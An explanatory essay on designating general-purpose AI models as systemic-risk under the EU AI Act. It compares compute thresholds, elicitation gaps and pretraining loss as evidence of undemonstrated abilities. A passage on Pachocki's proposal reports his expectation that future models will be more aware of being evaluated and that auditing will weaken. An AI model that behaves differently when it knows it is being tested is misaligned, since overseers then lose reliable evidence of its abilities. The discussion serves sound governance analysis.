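# How to decide which general-purpose AI models count as high-capability or systemic-risk when their abilities are not fully known

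## What a designation decides, and why developers do not fully know their models

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. Some laws and company policies attach extra duties to the most capable of these models, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network calls for more care than one that can only draft letters. A model's designation is the decision about whether it belongs to this class, which may follow automatically from a rule or come from an authority's ruling.

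The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, attaches such duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name. Designation adds heavier duties. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, test it adversarially, report serious incidents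 to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse.

A company must give the authorities an evaluation of its model's systemic risks only once the model is in the class, which makes designation harder. An authority that wants to see such an evaluation before deciding has to ask a company that is not yet required to provide it, or do the work itself.

Developers do not fully know what their own models can do. An authority can respond by extrapolation, inferring untested abilities from data about the model's training or from abilities it has already shown. Or it can require direct assessment, in which the model is tested for the specific ability that the rule targets. Both methods sometimes miss a model that has the ability, or raise a false alarm by designating one that lacks it. A false alarm takes a company's time and money, while a missed model leaves a dangerous ability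 without evaluation, incident reports or protection against theft. How much the consequences differ in severity depends on the ability.

### How a model comes by its abilities

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, the fixed scheme of calculation that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters, starting with pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Engineers call this self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label anything. The average error that remains in the predictions is the pretraining loss.

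After pretraining, the developer post-trains the model on examples of good answers and on judgements of the model's own answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can add a great deal of ability, but the pretraining loss does not reflect it because the developer measured that loss earlier. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

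People find out what a general-purpose model can do by trying it, because nobody lists all its abilities in advance and builds them in one by one. A company that makes a face-recognition system chooses the task first and then trains for it, so the specification describes fairly well what the product can do. Pretraining a general-purpose model has one target, predicting the next piece of text, and the model may learn whatever helps with that, including grammar, chemistry and the habits of programmers. Post-training weakens this contrast somewhat, because developers do choose to train for mathematics or programming. But a model that has learned to repair programs has probably also learned part of what it takes to break them, even if nobody trained it to do so.

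Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) wrote in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that a model's creators and users may not know all its capabilities even after training, and that some are discovered only when someone gives the model a particular kind of input. They also described emergence, in which a model with 100 billion parameters may manage tasks that a model of the same architecture with one billion cannot. By late 2022, one researcher had counted more than a hundred such abilities in language models. Those models are long obsolete, but European legislators accepted in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the part of the Act's preamble on classification, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

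### Three gaps in knowledge

"We do not know what the model can do" can describe at least three different situations. Suppose a rule is about a model's ability to find exploitable flaws in software.

In the simplest case, the model would find flaws if asked, but nobody has asked it. This happens easily because there are far more possible tasks than any test suite covers. Uuk and colleagues compared some candidate lists of tasks: BIG-bench, a well-known collection of tests for language models, contained 213 tasks, while O\*NET, an American database of occupations, had about 19,500 task statements, and new products keep creating tasks that are on neither list. The hard part is thinking of an ability to test for. Once an evaluator has done that, a test can begin to show whether the model has it.

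Evaluators can also miss an ability because they test for it poorly. A model may fail when asked once in plain words but succeed with a better prompt, a tool for running code, or more attempts. Using such means to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and small changes can matter. Uuk and colleagues recount that language models improved when researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3, found that suitable prompts let them use GPT-3's other abilities through the game's storytelling interface.

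Repeating a test can alone change the result. A model that finds the flaw in 2 per cent of independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent, of finding it at least once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator who stops after five attempts has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A failed test therefore reflects the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts as well as the model's ability.

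In the remaining situation, the model does not have the ability yet. It cannot find flaws on the day of the decision, however well the evaluator works, but it can a year later because someone has trained it further or put it inside a better scaffold (software that lets a model plan, call tools and check its own work over many steps). No test of the model as delivered can detect this, so the authority has to forecast what other people will build. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows that some models below the state of the art may still pose systemic risks, "for example, through reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

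The line between poor elicitation and later additions is not sharp. The same scaffold counts as elicitation if the developer tries it before release, but as an addition if a customer invents it afterwards. The cases differ in whether the developer could have discovered the ability in time, which seems a reasonable basis for a legal distinction. An ability that falls into any of these gaps is an undemonstrated ability, meaning something a model can do, or could do with better prompting, tools or further training, that nobody has yet seen it do.

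### Whether to classify the model or the system

Tools and scaffolds raise the question of what an authority is classifying. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They proposed that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and architecture, and "system" should mean the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a company that gives a model a web browser builds a new system without changing the model, whereas retraining the parameters does change it.

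An AI's abilities depend on both the model and the system built around it. Whether it can break into a network, for example, depends on the model's parameters and on whether it can run commands, keep notes and try again. An authority that classifies the model has one fairly stable object and one company to deal with, but it must decide how far to take into account what others could build around it. Classifying systems instead lets the authority test what has actually been built, but it must start again whenever one of perhaps thousands of downstream firms adds a tool, and most of those firms know little about how the model was made.

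The boundary between model and system also determines who is responsible for what. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned the ChatGPT service in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the data might by then have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not reach it. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms but only 43 of an AI model. The AI Act likewise defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

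The Act nevertheless places systemic risk at the level of the model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A provider that builds its own model into a product and sells the product has the model's duties as well as the system's, according to a recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The division is less clear in practice, because the European Commission has said in its answers about AI agents that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" for designation, and tools are components of a system under Sun and colleagues' definition.

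### The criteria in the EU AI Act

Three definitions carry the classification, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* gives them with the amendments of 2026 worked in.

Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however the provider markets it, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover a model they never release to the public.

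Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model and pass the results on.

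Point 64 sets a relative standard that rises whenever the best models improve, and it doesn't name any specific ability. A model could therefore meet the standard without being able to do anything dangerous, and could later stop meeting it without having changed. The Commission's examples of systemic risk are much more specific, such as lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons. Being as capable as the best models is different from being able to help make a weapon, but the Act uses the first as a stand-in for the second.

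The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks and other indicators. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, counting synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but the provider may try to rebut this under Article 52. The second way is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. In making that decision, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which are reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of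 general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and are of very different kinds.

| Annex XIII criterion | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Training input; supports extrapolation |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Training input; supports extrapolation |
| (c) Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Training input; supports extrapolation |
| (d) Kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences | Design; suggests which abilities to look for |
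| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Demonstrated ability, together with features of the surrounding system |
| (f) Reach in the internal market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Use, whatever the ability |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Use, whatever the ability |

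Criterion (e) can support either direct assessment or extrapolation. An evaluation in which the model tries to find real software flaws tests that ability directly. The Commission extrapolates if it concludes from a high score on a general benchmark that the model can probably find such flaws. The criteria about users involve neither method. They also fit a little awkwardly with point 65, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and treats reach only as a way for those capabilities to do harm.

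So the Act contains both answers to the problem of unknown abilities. The definition in point 64 relies on what people have observed the most advanced models do. Recital 111 relies on prediction. Under it, thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, and training compute is "one of the relevant approximations". The definition's wording allows for both, because "recorded" describes only the leading models that set the standard, and the model under examination only has to possess capabilities that match theirs. On a literal reading, an ability that a leading model has not demonstrated does not raise the standard. An ability that the model under examination has not yet demonstrated does count towards meeting it, provided that someone can show by test or inference that the model has it.

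Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues had already made the same choice in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). They wanted the term "general purpose AI system" to cover any system that can carry out many distinct tasks, or be adapted to do so, including some it was not specifically trained for. This definition covers both abilities a system has shown and abilities it could acquire, but the proposal left open how to measure either.

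Uuk and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that proposal, took up the question of measurement the following year. They asked which systems are general-purpose, a lower bar than systemic risk, but ran into the same difficulty. Counting the tasks a system could perform in principle includes too many systems, since even a crude autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, though badly. Measured performance is a better filter, but it gives developers a reason to misrepresent what their systems can do. They also considered emergence and adaptability, meaning how readily a system learns new tasks. They advised counting a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four criteria, and added that a failure to observe emergent abilities might not be enough to rule a system out.

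The Union has not resolved the matter since. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when the state of the art makes this necessary, and the Commission has said it could change the compute figure or add further thresholds. But in February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given its rules on designation criteria a lower priority for the year. The amending regulation that followed in July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change points 63 to 65, Article 51 or Annex XIII. In the consolidated text, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is still the only figure that creates a legal presumption about a model's capabilities.

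## The case for classifying by training compute

The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP measures how much computation goes into training a model, although the law that uses it is about what models can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend this kind of rule in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call training compute the most suitable metric then available for finding general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's scrutiny, but admit that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Much of their case concerns what an authority can find out, how early and at what cost. In their view, a rough figure available before training can be more useful than a precise one obtained after release.

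### Why an authority might want a figure about training

The argument still depends on a link between compute and ability, and the evidence for that link comes from scaling laws. As training compute increases, a model's prediction error falls fairly regularly, so researchers can fit a curve to the errors of small models and use it to predict the error of a larger one. Models with lower error have tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models also pose more risk, because they can do more for a malicious user and because people use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm.

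Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Cohere, a company that develops language models, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere has an interest in the matter, but Heim and Koessler largely agree with this narrow claim. They accept that some models with high compute may be of little concern and that some with low compute could be dangerous.

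The stronger argument for using training compute is that it can be estimated early. Before training starts, a company must decide how large the model will be, how much text it will process and how many chips to reserve, and those decisions approximately determine the compute. An authority can therefore learn the figure before the model exists, and well before the company owes it an evaluation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that a company should notify the authorities when it commits the resources for pretraining, which is before anyone can test the model or count its users.

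Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A firm that rents out chips knows roughly how much computation a customer has bought and can confirm the amount without learning anything about the customer's methods. Erben and colleagues explain that an inspector can verify a declared training run by checking whether estimates made in different ways agree. Finding a run that a company never declared is harder, and for this they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

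Training compute is also proportional to the cost of chip time, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities, which could not afford to cross it, and puts the burden on companies that can pay for evaluations. According to Heim and Koessler, a company cannot easily evade the threshold, because with a given architecture and training method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress, not evasion. That distinction is fair to the company, but an authority relying on the threshold would miss the model in either case.

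California's law on frontier models reflects some of the same preferences. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the officials who recommend changes to the definition of a frontier developer to consider whether a company can tell before training that the definition covers it, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of dangerous abilities cannot meet the first criterion, because it needs a trained model, and would not easily meet the other two.

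### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the compute of pretraining from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens, *D*, which are the pieces of text that the model goes through:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

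6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU line and a little over a third of 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure in some American laws.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 chip, which has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. Chips in a large cluster never run at full speed for long, because they wait for data and for one another. If 50,000 A100s averaged 40 per cent of their peak, they would finish the example model in about 67 days.

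Counting from parameters needs care with unusual architectures such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. If the example model had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it would fall below the EU threshold. Counting from hardware avoids this problem, but the developer must know how heavily the chips were used and must separate the training run from the cluster's other work during those weeks.

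Heim and Koessler were not very concerned about such errors. When they wrote, the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 per cent equalled about ten weeks of growth. This is a good reason not to argue over small differences when setting a threshold. But the error matters to a company whose model comes out at 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> by one method and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the other, because the choice of method determines whether the model crosses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The argument also weakens if the compute of individual runs stops growing so fast.

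### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025) accept both methods, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". They also set a lower compute threshold for general-purpose models. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with one billion parameters, trained on the 15 trillion tokens of the example, would need 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, just under that threshold.

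Which operations to count is more contentious. The Act counts the compute used for everything a developer does before release to enhance the model's capabilities, whereas Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pretraining. They argued that the scaling laws that justify the approach relate performance to pretraining compute, so nobody had evidence about what a cumulative total predicts. They added that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Fine-tuning compute was also impractical to measure, they said, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

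A year later, Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study, which recommended the opposite default. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and would allow exclusions only under clear criteria. They acknowledge that the subject had moved quickly and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Individual authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the study. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says that this study and its companions informed the Commission's guidelines.

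The change of default makes sense if later stages of training now contribute more to a model's abilities, but it also makes compute harder to count. When developers distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, or merge the parameters of several models into one, someone must decide how much of the earlier models' compute counts toward the new model. Erben and colleagues offer rules for this, but they had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with companies' employees. They found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training.

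According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and even then it need only document the modification. For the example model, one-third is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than enough to train a new model that crosses the systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning, at 1 per cent or even 14 per cent of the original compute, falls well below the one-third threshold. The Commission intends this, because it wants to spare the many firms that adapt models for their own products. But the test measures only how much compute a firm adds, and a firm can make a model considerably more capable with very little compute.

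### Ability without much training compute

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. By their figures, fine-tuning adds far less compute than that. For example, if a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and uses another 14 per cent on post-training, the total is 5.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU threshold. If the improvement falls in the range they cite, the model now performs like one with between 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of pretraining and no post-training. The Act includes post-training compute in the total, but this closes very little of the gap because the total doesn't measure how much post-training improved the model.

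The cost estimates date from 2023 and 2024, before developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the share of compute that goes into post-training is probably larger now. That would make a cumulative count more informative, but the scaling laws, which describe pretraining, would apply to a smaller share of it.

Training compute does not include the computation done when a model is used. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it is allowed more steps. Each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter. A million tokens from the example model would take about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, a tiny fraction of what its training took, and a user with enough money can pay for many millions of them. Two users can therefore get quite different abilities from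 the same model, even though its training compute is the same for both.

The boundary between use and training has also become harder to draw. If a developer has the model write solutions and then trains it on the good ones, the chips run the model as they would in ordinary use, but the output is synthetic training data, and the Act's count includes the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues mention self-play, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the games. Playing the games takes a large share of the computation, and similar methods are now appearing in language models. They conclude that the correlation between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened, though they still regard compute as the best proxy available before release.

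### The same ability for less

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through better data, architectures and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many models on one scale of ability and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. On that estimate, a developer could match the example model one year later with

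3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 6 = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

which is below the EU line. The new model would have the same abilities as the old one and none of the presumption that goes with them. In fact the required compute would drop below 10<sup>25</sup> after less than nine months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. It depends on which models are used as the starting point, since it is easy to improve on a developer who used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. The gain may also differ with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new architecture might save a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A yearly rate taken from the largest models may therefore overstate what a smaller developer gains. Still, a lower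 rate would not change the conclusion for the EU line much. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed to match the example model's ability would fall to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after one year, and would fall below the line about two months later.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose of the compute threshold. The Act's standard rises with the best models, so after a year of rapid progress the example model may no longer meet it. If the threshold is meant to track that standard, the authority has missed nothing when a newer model with the same abilities escapes the presumption. But if the example model could help someone make a pathogen, so could the cheaper copy, which a company with a sixth of the budget could build. A fixed compute threshold therefore gets steadily worse at catching any particular dangerous ability.

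Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using it to track a specific level of capability over time, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult. The relative approach is sensible because progress that all developers share lowers the compute they all need for a given capability, and so doesn't change the ranking. The ranking does depend on the leading developers being about equally efficient, so that the one that uses the most compute also has the best model.

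On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published evidence against that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders could have made this error by extrapolating from earlier models. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from the example model in 2024, the rate Heim and Koessler reported, a run in 2026 would have taken nearly 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

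Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan considers pretraining loss a far better indicator of a model's ability than total training compute, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that many of the models had used considerably less. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

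The disclosure weakens the case for the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP less than the case for one at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can still exceed 10<sup>25</sup> several times over, and nothing in the disclosure puts a frontier model below the EU threshold. The word "most" in the disclosure also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for one of them. If he is right, training compute still distinguishes Anthropic's strongest models from its others. It is not a reliable way to compare them with the models of a company whose methods are better or worse.

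Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's own accounts support this. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of a developer's computation goes into experiments, generating data and serving customers. The experiments produce better methods, but they are not part of any one model's training run. A rule based on the compute of individual models therefore leaves out a large part of the spending that makes those models capable.

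The disclosure also matters for outside verification. An inspector who watches large clusters for undeclared training runs is assuming that dangerous models need large clusters. As backslashN observed, proposals for international agreements that rely on verifying compute become harder to carry out if a frontier model needs less compute than people had assumed.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute can answer most of these objections with an argument that Heim and Koessler made before much of the evidence came in. They recommend compute as an "initial filter", not as the final test of how dangerous a model is. A model that crosses the threshold comes to the authority's attention, its developer evaluates it, and the evaluation determines which safeguards it needs. The authority may demand some precautions at once, provided that it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. *The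 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, similarly concludes that compute is an inexpensive way to screen for models that may need scrutiny, and that it works best in combination with other measures.

The reply works well against false alarms. If a developer uses an enormous amount of computation to train a mediocre model, the evaluation will show that it is mediocre, and the mistake will have led only to one unnecessary evaluation. The Act similarly lets a provider rebut the presumption.

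The second stage cannot catch models that the compute filter misses, because it examines only those that the filter selects. A model with modest compute may therefore go unevaluated even if it performs far better than its compute would suggest. The Commission can still designate such a model by its own decision, but it needs some reason to look, such as a worrying test result or an alert from the scientific panel, and by then somebody has already noticed what the model can do. Models with modest compute and abilities that nobody has yet seen are still missed, and the problem of unknown abilities is worst among them.

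An authority can narrow the gap by setting a low threshold, and there are signs that companies accept this. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the one in the American laws. But a lower threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

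Raising the threshold would keep the class small, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognized this conflict but did not resolve it. They wrote that a threshold should fall as developers need less compute for the same ability, but rise if models above it prove harmless or if it begins to burden firms with few resources. If the Commission lowered its threshold to keep pace with a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, it would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a little over two and a half years. Models start to count as general-purpose at that level, so the systemic-risk class would then contain every general-purpose model.

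Defending compute as a filter means conceding that it does not measure what a model can do. Heim and Koessler name several measures that would track risk better, including capability evaluations and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for efficiency. They prefer the raw count because an authority can obtain it early and cheaply, but they say other metrics become more relevant as compute becomes a worse proxy for risk. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this has begun to happen. However, an authority can still get the compute figure from a developer's plans before training starts, which is impossible with any measure of the finished model. Compute therefore remains hard to replace for deciding which companies must tell the authorities what they are about to build.

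## The case for classifying by pretraining loss

Unlike training compute, which is an input, pretraining loss measures part of what training produces. A developer who finds a better architecture gets a lower loss from the same amount of compute. Loss therefore reflects the efficiency gains, from better data or algorithms, that make a fixed compute threshold less reliable every year.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the engineer looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The engineer does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *t* of a text with *T* tokens, the cross-entropy loss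 is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>T</sub>*)

and the perplexity is its exponential, e<sup>*L*</sup>. For this reason engineers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is about 1.54, which gives a perplexity of about 4.6. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. The model must not have trained on the test text, or it could score well from memory.

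### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He holds that most AI techniques for particular abilities only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, because a token to which the model gave probability *p* takes only about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store. He therefore sees progress in compression as the main source of surprising new abilities, regardless of which methods produced it or how much of the work AI did itself.

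To support this, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked certain loss levels to particular abilities. The table follows *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), with perplexities calculated from the losses.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, on which OpenAI built its reasoning models |
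| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The last row is the purest example of extrapolation. An authority that extrapolates usually has an ability in mind, such as finding software flaws, and asks whether the evidence makes it likely. Pachocki names no ability and infers only that something important will appear, because something important appeared at earlier levels. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and added that developers may not be testing for them today.

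That is a weak basis for saying what a model can do, but a loss figure can be a reason for caution about abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki also expects models in the window to be more aware of being evaluated, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less effective. If he is right, direct assessment will become less reliable just as the new abilities appear. According to 机器之心, he also claims that loss does not reach a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

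The evidence for the pattern is a handful of levels that Pachocki labelled after seeing what the models could do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on the graph. The remark supports Pachocki's claim that the abilities will be a surprise, but it also means that nobody has tested the graph as a forecasting tool.

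Before the proposal was made, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that emergent abilities be studied by loss instead of by model size or training compute. They compared models that had reached the same loss with different sizes and amounts of data. If such models have the same abilities, an authority that knows a model's loss doesn't need to know its size or training compute.

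Pachocki proposed using loss for pacing, which means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. Developers would agree "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He did not propose loss as a legal test of which models carry extra duties. Designation would need a stronger measure than pacing in one respect, because an authority must justify treating two particular models differently, but the demands would be lower in another, because a designated company may still go on training.

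### A sudden change of slope

OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

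The internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later at the faster rate, or almost a year and a half later at the slower one. The faster rate is based on only about nine months of data, so an authority would have very little evidence for predicting when models will enter Pachocki's window.

METR also warned against converting loss directly into ability. 机器之心 reports that METR found the fall in loss had sped up fourfold to tenfold, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, had not sped up as much. Either the extra predictive skill takes time to turn into useful ability, or the relation between the two measures changes. In either case, an authority could not choose an index score and convert it into a loss threshold.

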